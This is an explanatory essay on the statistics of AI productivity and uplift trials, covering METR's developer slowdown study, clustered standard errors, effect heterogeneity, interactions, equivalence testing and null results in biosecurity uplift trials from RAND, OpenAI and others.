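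The trial is therefore strong evidence that these developers expected too much of AI, and much weaker evidence that AI slowed them down at all. Even afterwards, they estimated that AI had saved them 20%, which is still 5 standard errors from the measured result. If their forecast of a 24% saving had been right, the trial would have had more than 90% power to detect it (our arithmetic).

In remarks published in August 2025 on how it communicated the study, METR called "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust takeaway than "AI slows down developers". It noted that one end of the interval was close to 0%, while the whole interval was far from the forecasts. It also expected the gap between forecasts and results to generalize to more settings than the particular slowdown. METR considered titling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but built the title around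 the slowdown because it was confident in the measurement's internal validity. The slowdown was also in some tension with METR's earlier research on AI capabilities, so METR thought playing it down could mislead people.

Internal validity means that the trial measured the right thing for these developers and tasks. It protects against bias, but not against the chance variation that makes the slowdown uncertain. A headline about the slowdown put the less certain finding first, and readers who saw only the chart could easily miss how close the interval came to zero.

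The estimated slowdown may also be too large if the result became famous because it was statistically significant. Suppose AI really made these tasks take 10% longer. A trial this precise would then reach significance less than a quarter of the time, and its significant estimates of a slowdown would average about 22% (our arithmetic). The observed 19% is therefore as consistent with a true slowdown of 10% as with one of 19%.

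### Carry-over between tasks

These calculations assume that the standard error is right. Soon after publication, critics objected that it could not be, because the regression treats the unexplained part of each task's time as independent of the arm and of every other task. METR let the developers do their tasks in any order. People tire over a run of tasks and get faster with an unfamiliar tool as they use it, so the time a task takes depends partly on what came before it. The critics concluded that the regression overstates the precision of the result, and that it would be more honest to just report the average times and their spread.

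Fatigue and learning do limited harm if they are unrelated to the random assignment. They then affect both arms alike and add noise, which the standard error already includes. Tasks done on the same day may resemble each other, but METR randomized each task separately, so the resemblance doesn't systematically favor either arm. In a trial that randomizes teams, by contrast, everyone in a team shares both the same influences and the same arm.

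The problem is worse if a task's arm influences when the developer does it. A developer who does the non-AI tasks first, while fresh, would do the AI tasks when tired, making AI look slower than it is. Doing the AI tasks first would hide part of a slowdown. Suppose tasks in the second half of a developer's list take 10% longer, and 70% of the AI tasks fall there but only 30% of the others. This would make AI look about 4% slower than it is. Removing that bias would lower the estimated slowdown to 15% and shift the interval to about −2% to +34% (our arithmetic). The slowdown would no longer be statistically significant, but the gap between the estimate and the forecast would barely narrow.

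No developer reported choosing tasks in this way, but Becker and colleagues did not have access to the developers' entire workflows and say they cannot fully rule it out. Giving each developer more tasks would shrink the standard error but would not reduce this bias.

Work in one arm can also affect later work in the other. Someone who lets an AI write part of a program may know that code less well when returning to it without AI. Becker and colleagues also mention that developers who use AI heavily may lose some of their unassisted skill. Their tasks without AI would then take longer than if they had never had it, making AI seem more helpful than it is.

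#### What METR's checks can show

METR checked its error bars in several ways. The first version of the paper used standard errors that assume the same spread for every task. A revised version later in July 2025 replaced them with HC3 standard errors, which remain valid when some tasks are less predictable than others. The revision also reported standard errors that allow one developer's tasks to resemble each other, and these were similar. Another method, which repeatedly redraws developers and then tasks from the data, gave somewhat wider intervals. This matters for the claim of a slowdown because an interval only 13% wider would include zero.

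To check whether developers improved with practice, METR left out up to the first eight AI tasks that each developer did, and the slowdown stayed about the same. This is weak evidence against learning, because leaving out eight tasks per developer leaves only 29 of the 136 AI tasks, from nine developers. A 19% slowdown estimated from those 29 tasks would have an interval of roughly −8% to +53% (our arithmetic from the task counts), so the analysis could miss a substantial improvement.

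A second check grouped tasks by the developer's hours of experience with Cursor. The effect of AI showed no clear trend up to 50 hours. Beyond that, AI appeared to cut task time by about 25%, but that group contained only one developer. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and also belonged in the group, which moved its estimate to roughly zero.

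Other checks tested the recorded times and the missing data:

- On the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the length of the recordings and 24% by the developers' own time reports.
- About one task in nine had no final review by the end of the study, and METR had to fill in the time spent on revisions afterwards. Two deliberately extreme ways of doing so gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%.
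- Three developers failed to finish some of their tasks without AI. Leaving these developers out raised the slowdown to 42%, while keeping only the developers who had finished everything gave 21%.

All of these estimates show a slowdown, so it is unlikely that poor timekeeping or unfinished tasks produced it. Their agreement is weaker evidence against chance, because every check uses the same tasks and the same random assignment. Some of the estimates are also not statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.079, any estimate below about 17% is nonsignificant, and the 14% figure would have an interval of about −2% to +33% (our arithmetic). None of the checks addresses the order in which developers did the two kinds of task.

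METR later released the data for each task. *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) describes a version prepared for teaching statistics, which lists the developer, forecasts, arm and times for all 246 tasks. Outsiders could use it to check the result without assuming independence. They would redo the coin flips thousands of times, keeping every recorded time unchanged, and count how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one, which is the same idea that Fisher's exact test applies to pass rates. The check remains valid however tired the developers were, provided that the flips did not change the order of their work. Reinhart's version does not include the date or order of completion, so it cannot be used to test that condition.

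### When people cannot switch between arms

*Bloom* shows why many measurements per person are not enough by themselves. Participants used an exercise app for four weeks, some with an AI coach and some without, while wearable devices recorded their activity. The minimum detectable effect was half as large for a change within persons as for a difference between the two conditions. Participants in both conditions became significantly more active, and the share who met the recommended weekly amount of exercise doubled. Because participants without the AI coach also improved, the change cannot be credited to the coach.

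The AI coach's effect on activity can be estimated only by comparing the conditions, so the precision of the estimate depends on the 54 people in the trial, however many days of data each one provided. The trial showed no advantage for the coach in activity levels, but its minimum detectable effect was 0.78 SD, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its researchers say they did not design it to establish significant differences between the conditions. METR's repeated tasks were more useful because each developer did some with AI and others without it.

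*Bloom* could not easily have copied that design. People who had the coach reported stronger beliefs in the benefits of exercise and more self-compassion when they missed a goal. If the researchers had taken the coach away after two weeks, those attitudes would probably have remained, and results from the weeks without AI would have included part of the coach's effect. Shen and Tamkin's trial of coding skill had the same constraint. Once programmers have learned a new library with AI, they cannot learn it from scratch again without AI, so a trial that gives each person several tasks needs a different library, of similar difficulty, for each one.

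## How do differences among experts and tasks widen the uncertainty?

METR's 246 tasks gave a fairly precise estimate of AI's effect on 16 developers. Most readers want to know its effect on experienced developers in general, which can differ if AI helps some people more than others. Statisticians call this variation in the effect across people or tasks *effect heterogeneity*.

Suppose AI makes half of all developers take 40% longer and saves the other half 29% of their time. These effects cancel on the log scale, so the average effect is zero. A trial that happens to recruit ten developers whom AI slows down and six whom it speeds up will find that AI adds 9% to working time, however precisely it measures each of them. That estimate would be correct for those 16 developers but not for developers in general. A sample of 16 is at least as lopsided as ten to six, in one direction or the other,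 about 45% of the time (our arithmetic).

### When to cluster standard errors

METR's ordinary standard error treats each task as independent evidence. A *clustered* standard error allows one person's results to be correlated, so it also reflects how much the effect varies between people.

Researchers often cluster standard errors because results from the same person or place resemble each other. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that this reason is too loose, since it would justify clustering a study of education and wages by age group as easily as by state. They base the decision on the study's design. Researchers should cluster if they sampled groups from a larger population of groups or assigned whole groups to an arm. Otherwise, they should not, even when clustering would change the standard error.

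When a trial assigns each person or team to a single arm, researchers have to cluster standard errors by person or team, whatever question they are asking. METR assigned individual tasks to arms, so whether to cluster depends on the question. The ordinary standard error is right for the effect on these 16 developers. For the effect on developers like them, researchers should cluster by developer, because the 16 are a sample from a much larger group. If AI had the same effect on everyone, clustering would make little difference.

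Abadie and colleagues' simulation shows that clustering can greatly overstate uncertainty. They created a population of ten million people in 100 groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half the groups and lowered it by 1 in the others, so its average effect was zero. They then repeatedly sampled 1% of the people, about half of whom had been randomly assigned to the treatment. The clustered standard error was more than ten times the ordinary one, yet the ordinary one gave accurate confidence intervals because every sample included people from all 100 groups, leaving no unseen groups to add uncertainty. If the 100 groups had been a small sample from thousands, the clustered standard error would have been right.

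The usual clustered formula assumes that the participants are a tiny fraction of the population they are drawn from, as METR's 16 developers are of experienced open-source developers. If a trial recruited half of all the specialists in a small field, the clustered standard error would be too large and the ordinary one too small. The 2022 revision of *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* proposes new estimators for such cases.

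Clustered standard errors account only for chance in who ends up in the sample. METR found its developers through its professional networks and by contacting active contributors. People recruited that way may differ systematically from other developers, and no standard error accounts for such differences.

### Three parts of the uncertainty

When each person works in both arms, the uncertainty about people and tasks in general has three parts:

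SE² ≈ τ_P²/P + τ_T²/T + 4σ²/N

P is the number of people, T the number of different tasks, and N the total number of results. The SD of AI's effect is τ_P across people and τ_T across tasks, and σ is the SD of the remaining noise in each result. Adding people reduces the uncertainty from differences between people, τ_P²/P, but giving the same people more tasks does not. Adding different tasks reduces the uncertainty from differences between tasks, and adding results of any kind reduces the uncertainty from noise.

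Each task in METR's trial was done once, in one arm, so differences between tasks can't be separated from noise. The standard error of 0.079 therefore already includes both, but it includes almost none of the variation in AI's effect among developers. If that variation had an SD of 0.3 on the log scale (an assumed figure), it alone would give a standard error of 0.3/√16 = 0.075 with 16 developers, however many tasks they did. The combined standard error would be √(0.079² + 0.075²) = 0.109, which would widen the interval around the 19% slowdown from (+2%, +39%) to (−4%, +47%), a range that includes zero.

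The next table repeats the calculation for smaller spreads (our arithmetic).

| SD of AI's effect among developers | Change in time for the middle two-thirds of developers | Standard error | 95% interval for the average | Distance from the developers' forecast (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +19% for everyone | 0.079 | +2% to +39% | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | +8% to +32% | 0.083 | +1% to +40% | 5.4 |
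| 0.2 | −3% to +45% | 0.093 | −1% to +43% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | −12% to +61% | 0.109 | −4% to +47% | 4.1 |

If AI's effect varies across developers with an SD of about 0.17, the interval reaches zero. The claim that AI slows down developers like these therefore depends on how similar the effect is among them. Even with an SD of 0.3, the result is four standard errors from these developers' forecast of a 24% saving, so the claim that they expected too much of AI does not depend on that similarity.

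If the spread is 0.3, recruiting more developers helps much more than lengthening the trial:

| Developers | Tasks in total | Standard error | Smallest detectable saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 246 | 0.109 | 26% |
| 16 | 492 | 0.094 | 23% |
| 16 | 1,080 | 0.084 | 21% |
| 16 | no limit | 0.075 | 19% |
| 123 | 246 | 0.084 | 21% |
| 64 | 984 | 0.054 | 14% |

We calculated these figures from the 2.8 rule, which is slightly optimistic for 16 developers. If AI affected everyone equally, a trial with 16 developers and 1,080 tasks could detect a 10% saving. If the effect varied among developers with a spread of 0.3, the same trial could detect only a 21% saving, and so could a trial with 123 developers doing two tasks each. With that spread, even a trial that gave 16 developers unlimited time would detect a true 19% slowdown only about 64% of the time.

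The formula assumes that everyone contributes the same number of tasks. If eight developers did 25 tasks each and the other eight did 6 each, the average would mostly describe the busier eight, and the 16 would provide about as much information on the spread between people as 12 equal contributors (our arithmetic). Researchers can instead give every developer equal weight, which estimates the effect for a typical developer. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) does this as a check in an observational study of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Most developers in the study opened few pull requests, so the equally weighted results are much less precise. One estimate was +3.7 percentage points, with an interval from −5.5 to +12.9.

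#### Too few tasks

A small set of tasks limits a trial just as a small set of people does. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a new therapy for depression, where researchers want conclusions that hold for other therapists as well as other patients. Adding patients doesn't help if the same few therapists treat them all.

The 96 Google engineers in Paradis and colleagues' trial all did the same task, so T was 1. The estimated time saving of 21% may be accurate for that task. But if AI's effect varies among similar tasks with an SD of 0.2, the interval for such tasks in general would stretch at least from a 47% saving to a 17% increase, however many engineers took part (our arithmetic). METR's trial had the opposite weakness, with many different tasks but few people.

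### How much does AI's effect vary among developers?

Researchers could use METR's public data to estimate how much the effect of AI varies. Reinhart asks students whether their model should let the effect vary by developer, but gives no answer. The published results contain only indirect evidence of this variation.

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect for each developer separately and found a slowdown for 12 of the 16 (75%). AI may not have helped the other four, because with about 15 tasks each, one developer's estimate has a standard error of about 0.32. If AI slowed everyone by exactly 19%, chance would still make about 29% of the developers look faster with it. If the true effect varied among developers with a spread of 0.3, about 34% would look faster. The observed 25% is consistent with either case (our arithmetic).

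If the spread of effects across developers were 0.3, clustering by developer should have raised METR's standard error by nearly 40%. Clustering barely changed it, which suggests a smaller spread but doesn't rule out 0.3. Even if the 16 developers' separate estimates varied exactly as much as noise alone predicts, the 95% interval for the spread would run from zero to about 0.37 (our arithmetic, assuming equal numbers of tasks per developer and normally distributed effects). A trial with 16 people is too small to estimate the spread precisely enough to show how far the average generalizes.

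#### The reanalysis of METR's late-2025 data

A *random-slopes* model gives each developer their own baseline speed and their own AI effect, and assumes that the effects follow a bell curve. It estimates the average effect, the spread of effects and each developer's effect together. The model pulls each developer's estimate toward the average, and pulls noisier estimates further, so that a few lucky tasks don't make a developer appear to benefit enormously. With METR's 15 or so tasks per developer, an estimate would keep about 47% of its distance from the average if the true spread were 0.3, but only 9% if it were 0.1 (our arithmetic).

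*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) fitted such a model to the public data from METR's follow-up trial. The estimated average saving was 7%, and the highest for any developer was 25%. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the 25% is only a rough estimate of the largest saving.

The spread can be roughly calculated from the two figures, which are 0.215 apart on the log scale. If a few dozen developers took part, the most extreme would typically lie a little over two SDs from the average, so the estimates have an SD of about 0.1. The true spread should be larger, because the model has pulled the estimates together. If it is between 0.1 and 0.2, METR's early-2025 interval would only just include or exclude zero for developers in general. We inferred this spread from a later trial with different tools and partly different developers,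 and it may be too low. In the follow-up, 30% to 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the data may be missing some of the largest savings.

To see how much the missing tasks could matter, TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that their savings were near the top of the observed range. Under these assumptions, the overall saving was 20%. TFD presents this as a heuristic rather than a correction, because nobody has data on the missing tasks.

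TFD also found that AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because it made the difference larger, so the size of the gap is not reliable. The early-2025 trial gives some independent support for its direction. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks with a forecast saving of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. Developers may therefore have a fair idea of where AI helps most, even though they expect too much of it overall.

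### Why subgroup claims need far larger samples

Readers often ask whether AI helped novices more than experts, or helped more on easy tasks than on hard ones. These questions are about an *interaction*, meaning a difference between two effects, and a trial estimates interactions much less precisely than average effects. Gelman's rule of thumb, explained in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), is that interactions need 16 times the sample.

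The factor of 16 has two sources. In a trial of N people, with half in each group and half of each group in each arm, the average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N. Each group has only N/2 people, so the standard error of its effect is √2 times as large. The interaction is the difference between the two groups' effects, so it combines both errors, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again, to 4σ/√N. That is twice the standard error of the average effect, so matching the precision takes four times as many people. Gelman also assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, and detecting an effect half as large takes another factor of four.

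The second step depends on the subject. Gelman gives three cases with the same average effect of 20:

| Effect in one group | Effect in the other group | Difference | Sample needed, compared with the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | the same |

Kelly and colleagues estimate that such tests need about four times the sample, which matches the middle row, where AI helps one group three times as much as the other. The factor of 16 applies to a smaller difference between the groups and assumes they are equal in size. If only one participant in ten is in the smaller group, the factor rises to about 44 (our arithmetic).

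Under Gelman's assumptions, a trial with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for the interaction, and its significant estimates of the interaction are more than three times too large on average. He advises researchers to stop looking for statistical significance and accept that the estimates will be very uncertain, but he doesn't conclude that they should ignore interactions or assume that they are zero.

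Data Colada, a blog on research methods, also concludes that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes a much larger sample than detecting the effect in one group. Suppose a first study finds an effect in one group, and a second study adds another group to test whether the effect is weaker there. If the effect disappears in the new group, repeating the first study's group sizes gives 51% power instead of 80%. If the effect only drops by 70%, each group must be four times as large, and there are twice as many groups, so a first study of 100 people leads to a second study of 800.

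Data Colada suspects that many published interactions reflect flexible analysis, or a mistake in which researchers see a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in the other and conclude that the effects differ, without testing the difference itself. In METR's late-2025 data, for example, AI saved an estimated 18% of task time for developers from the first trial (from a 38% saving to a 9% increase) and 4% for new recruits (from a 15% saving to a 9% increase). The 14-point gap is only about one standard error (our arithmetic, treating the two estimates as independent).

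#### METR's warning about its subgroups

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the early-2025 slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed or unclear evidence for the other nine. One of the five is developers' familiarity with their own code. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well. Becker and colleagues call the analysis speculative and strongly caution against relying on any single piece of this evidence, because the trial lacks the power for multiple comparisons within subsets of the data.

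If METR split its 246 tasks into two equal groups, the difference between AI's effects on the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.16. The trial would reliably detect a difference only if it were at least as large as the difference between AI leaving one group's working time unchanged and adding 56% to the other's. If the true difference were half the size of the average slowdown, power would be about 9%. If METR had run 20 independent tests on characteristics that made no difference, the chance of at least one significant result would have been 64% (our arithmetic).

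Comparing groups of developers is even harder, because the spread between people adds uncertainty again. Seven of the 16 developers had used Cursor before the trial, and their slowdown was similar to that of the other nine. With a spread of 0.3, this comparison has a standard error of about 0.22, so it could easily miss an effect of experience that changed working time by half (our arithmetic). The similar results are therefore weak evidence that experience with Cursor makes no difference.

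#### How many teams a comparison between teams needs

Trials of whole teams or companies have the same problem and fewer potential participants. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulates software teams that build, release and repair their own code (DevOps). Teams start using AI at different times over a year, and 30% never do. In the simulation, AI raises the change failure rate, the share of releases that fail in production, by about 4 percentage points. The increase is about 5.6 points for teams with weaker testing, review and release practices and 2.8 points for stronger teams.

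Alenezi then drew 300 samples of teams at each of several sample sizes and counted how often a standard analysis detected these effects. With 48 teams, the analysis had 89% power to detect the average increase in failures. Its power to detect that stronger practices reduce this increase was only 61% with 192 teams and 91% with 384. Detecting the reduction therefore took about eight times as many teams for similar power. Gelman's reasoning implies a factor of about nine, because the difference between the groups is roughly two-thirds of the average effect (our arithmetic).

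These sample sizes come from a model with known adoption dates, no measurement error, and assumed effects informed by earlier research. Alenezi expects real measurement error to raise the required sample sizes. They also depend heavily on the outcome. With 12 simulated teams, the power to detect the effect on how often teams released software was at least 98%. A trial can have enough power for one outcome but far too little for another, or for the same outcome in subgroups.

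The simulation also shows that a subgroup difference can reverse when it is measured in relative rather than absolute terms. When three-quarters of code changes came from AI, the failure rate rose by 7.9 percentage points in a weaker team and 1.5 points in a stronger one. But the stronger team began with a failure rate below 2%, so its relative increase was larger, at 84% compared with 34% for the weaker team.

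Studies of working time have the same ambiguity. If AI saves everyone 20%, the log time ratio is the same for everyone, but someone with a ten-hour job saves two hours while someone with a one-hour job saves 12 minutes. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, based on the decision the study will inform. A manager deciding who should get a limited number of AI licenses needs to know the hours saved, while a forecaster estimating how much faster research will go usually needs the percentage.

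## When a small trial finds no effect, what has it ruled out?

The 95% interval around a nonsignificant result includes zero and a range of other effects, and the trial has ruled out only the effects outside it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the interval for working time ran from about seven minutes faster with AI to three minutes slower, which rules out an average saving of ten minutes but not one of five.

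Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether GPT-4 helps doctors diagnose written cases. Fifty physicians worked on up to six cases each, all with the usual reference sources and some with GPT-4 as well. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment the difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8 (p = 0.60). By our arithmetic, the interval implies a standard error of about 3.1 points and a minimum detectable effect of about 8.6, so a trial this precise would detect a true gain of 5 points only 37% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 did not raise these physicians' average score by 10 points, but it is too imprecise to show that GPT-4 did not help them.

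### Equivalence, non-inferiority and the smallest effect of interest

To show that an effect is negligible, researchers first have to specify how large an effect would matter. The *smallest effect of interest* is the smallest effect that would change the decision the trial is meant to inform. In an *equivalence test*, researchers conclude that two arms are practically the same if the whole confidence interval for the difference between them lies within this distance of zero, in either direction. In a *non-inferiority test*, which considers only one direction, they accept a new option if the interval rules out that it is worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin.

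What the physicians' interval of −4 to 8 rules out depends on the margin. If 10 points is the smallest difference that matters, the two arms are equivalent. If it is 5 points, equivalence is uncertain, because a gain of 6 or 7 remains possible. But a hospital that only wants to know whether GPT-4 lowers scores by 5 points or more can rule that out, since the lower limit is −4.

(The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which amounts to using a 90% interval. Here that would be about −3 to 7. The 95% interval is slightly stricter.)

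In trials of dangerous uses, the harm is that people do better with AI, so the upper end of the interval matters most. Anthropic's 2.8× limit for its acquisition-planning trial was a margin for judging that upper end.

If AI has no effect, ruling out an effect of a given size takes about as many people as detecting one. A trial of about 200 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.4 SD, would then have an 80% chance of producing a confidence interval whose upper limit is below 0.4 SD. If the true effect is 0.2 SD, the same chance of ruling out 0.4 SD requires nearly 800 people (our arithmetic).

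Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the data, because anyone who already knows that an interval ends at 8 can declare that only differences of 10 or more matter. The margin is different from the effect that researchers expect when they plan a trial. A trial may be large enough to detect the expected effect and still be unable to rule out a smaller one that would change the decision.

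### A trial of 153 novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial with a null result. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks relevant to biosecurity, over 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet only (76 people). The models were the leading ones of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests.

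The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Using a standard method for small proportions, we calculate an interval for the difference of about −10 to +7 percentage points.

The next table checks four effects that readers might care about against these two intervals. Hong and colleagues planned the trial around the first effect, and experts and experienced forecasters predicted the second in a companion survey.

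| Completion rate without AI → with AI | Ratio | Difference (points) | Does the ratio interval rule it out? | Does the difference interval rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% → 40.4% (planned) | 2.1 | 21.6 | No | Yes |
| 12% → 27% (forecast) | 2.3 | 15 | No | Yes |
| 6.6% → 13.2% (a doubling) | 2.0 | 6.6 | No | No, but only just |
| 6.6% → 19.7% (a tripling) | 3.0 | 13.2 | Yes | Yes |

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable a large share of novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks. It is poor evidence about whether AI multiplied a small chance of success, because only nine people in the trial succeeded. If four more people in the AI arm had finished, that arm's success rate would have been 1.6 times the control arm's instead of 0.8 times (our arithmetic). The result therefore offers some reassurance to readers who measure risk by how many extra people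 become capable, but not to those who ask whether AI doubles the number.

#### Why a trial of this size had so little power

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power with about 75 people per arm. Their calculation is correct for the rates they assumed, but those rates, which came from expert consultation and pilot testing, were far too high. Only 6.6% of people completed the sequence without AI. By our calculation, with about 76 people per arm, the trial had 80% power only if AI raised that rate to roughly 23% or more, about three and a half times as high.

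After the trial, Hong and colleagues calculated its power from the control arm's completion rate and hypothetical effects. This is legitimate, unlike calculating power from the observed effect. They report 36% power if AI doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them. These figures may be too high, since we get about 23% and 58% for the one-sided exact test they used.

A control arm can also do better than expected. More than half the people without AI succeeded at the cell culture task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. They suggest larger pilots to estimate baseline success rates, or longer trials that give participants time to finish.

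Cell culture was also where AI seemed to help most. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded, against 55.3% without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days earlier (p = 0.02). The difference in success rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.059, one-sided test), and its interval runs from about −2 to +28 percentage points (our arithmetic). Reporting only "not significant" would leave out that a gain of 20 points fits these data better than no gain.

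Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the same comparison gave 79.7% against 62.5%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025, or about 0.05 two-sided. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for making several. The assigned arm can also affect attendance after randomization, although similar numbers dropped out of the analysis in each arm, 13 with AI and 12 without.

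#### Counting partial progress

A pass-or-fail outcome gives little information when almost everyone fails, so Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. For 21 of the 22 steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI arm.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not 22 independent tests. Only people who complete an early step can go on to the next, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist. The tasks are also linked, since participants could begin one of them only after succeeding at cell culture. A model of the furthest step each person reached accounts for the link between steps, but not the link between tasks. For the four tasks, it gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. Each 95% interval still includes no effect, because excluding it would require a probability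 above 97.5%.

The finer outcome makes it more likely that AI gave novices some help, especially in getting started, but it doesn't show that this help would eventually have led to more completed sequences. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong answers on one of the later tasks. If such errors stop people near the end, faster early progress may make little difference to who finishes.

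#### The post-hoc estimate of 1.4 times

Hong and colleagues also combined the pass-or-fail results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. Such a model starts from assumptions about which effects are plausible and updates them with the data. It gives a *credible interval*, which contains the true effect with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right. The model allowed participants to differ in skill and the effect of AI to differ between tasks, and it used the results from each task to improve the estimates for the others.

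For a typical task of this kind, the model estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any improvement. For completion of the core sequence, it estimated a multiplier of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The simple ratio for the core sequence also has an upper limit of 2.62, but this is a coincidence, since that interval was calculated differently and describes a different quantity from the model's estimate for a typical task.

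The observed ratio for the core sequence was below 1, but the model's estimate is above 1 because it also uses data from the other tasks. This is reasonable if help with one task is a guide to help with another. With only five tasks, the trial provides little evidence about how far that holds.

Hong and colleagues present the upper limit as ruling out average effects above 2.6 times per task. That bound is useful, but it does not apply directly to a longer project. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of three independent steps by 1.4, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7 (our arithmetic). The largest possible ratio is also smaller for easier tasks. Since 55% succeeded at cell culture without AI, no tool could have multiplied the success rate by more than about 1.8.

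The model deserves less weight than the planned comparison because it is *post hoc*, meaning the researchers chose it after seeing the results. They turned to it because so few people had finished. Researchers in that position can try several models and may emphasize one that happens to show an effect. Hong and colleagues limited this risk by fitting four models, choosing among them by how well each predicted data left out of the fit, and publishing the code. The four gave similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks. A new trial with this model specified in advance would be a much stronger test than further analysis of the same 153 people.

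The trial also left out some of the difficulty of real projects. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models, partly because newer tools and more practiced users could do better.

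### Two null results from January 2024

Two earlier trials shaped the debate about AI and biological weapons. Both used models from 2023 and are now interesting mainly for how people read their results.

#### RAND's 12 teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning an attack. The main comparison included twelve teams. Four had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models from the summer of 2023. Each member had up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Experts rated the plans on a nine-point scale, and Mouton and colleagues calculated a viability score from the ratings.

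The teams without AI averaged 3.5 points, and the teams with AI averaged 0.22 points lower (p = 0.64). The report gives no interval, but we calculate one of about −1.2 to +0.8 points from the team scores it prints. The result therefore rules out an average gain large enough to reach the "satisfactory" range, which begins at 7, and makes an average gain of more than one point unlikely. A gain of half a point remains possible, and it might or might not matter. Each of the four scenarios had one team without AI and two with it, and comparing teams only within the same scenario raises the upper limit to about +1.0 (our arithmetic).

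Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0, and that they would need a sample ten times larger to detect one of 0.22. Both figures are too optimistic by the usual standard of 80% power. A difference of 1.0 is about the smallest estimate that could have reached significance, so a true effect of that size would have gone undetected half the time. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power was about 1.4 points. With 120 teams, power to detect a difference of 0.22 would be only about a third, and reaching 80% would take about 400 teams (our arithmetic from the team scores).

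Differences between teams caused most of this uncertainty. Mouton and colleagues judged that a team's composition probably mattered much more than its access to AI. Results from three extra teams with different backgrounds support this view. All three had AI, but one produced the highest-rated of all 15 plans and the other two produced the lowest and third-lowest. Part of the top plan's lead comes from how it was scored, because it had fewer raters and did not go through a final round of discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

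The report's key findings state that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond" what these models could assist with, but its closing pages state that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". The statistics support only the second, weaker statement. For the first, Mouton and colleagues also rely on chat logs, in which they saw no information that gave the teams a meaningful advantage over using the internet. One of the models refused many detailed questions, so the comparison tested the models together with their safeguards.

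#### OpenAI's 100 people and the dispute over significance

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on January 31, 2024, describes a larger trial with 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone answered five research questions in a session of up to five hours, and expert graders scored the answers on ten-point scales without knowing who had used AI.

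With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and summarized the finding as "at most a mild uplift". The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one, which may explain the experts' larger gains.

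OpenAI tested five measures separately for each of five questions and two groups, making 50 tests. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 92%. OpenAI therefore applied a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. If it counted all 50, a p-value had to fall below 0.001 to be significant.

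The correction guards against false positives but greatly reduces power. By our calculation, a one-sided test with 25 people per arm has nearly 80% power to detect an effect of 0.7 SD at the usual threshold, but only about 20% at a threshold of 0.001. OpenAI says its trial could detect only very large effects.

OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy, without correcting for other tests. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued that OpenAI's statistics understated the effect and that the press was wrong to reassure readers that the risk was slight at most.

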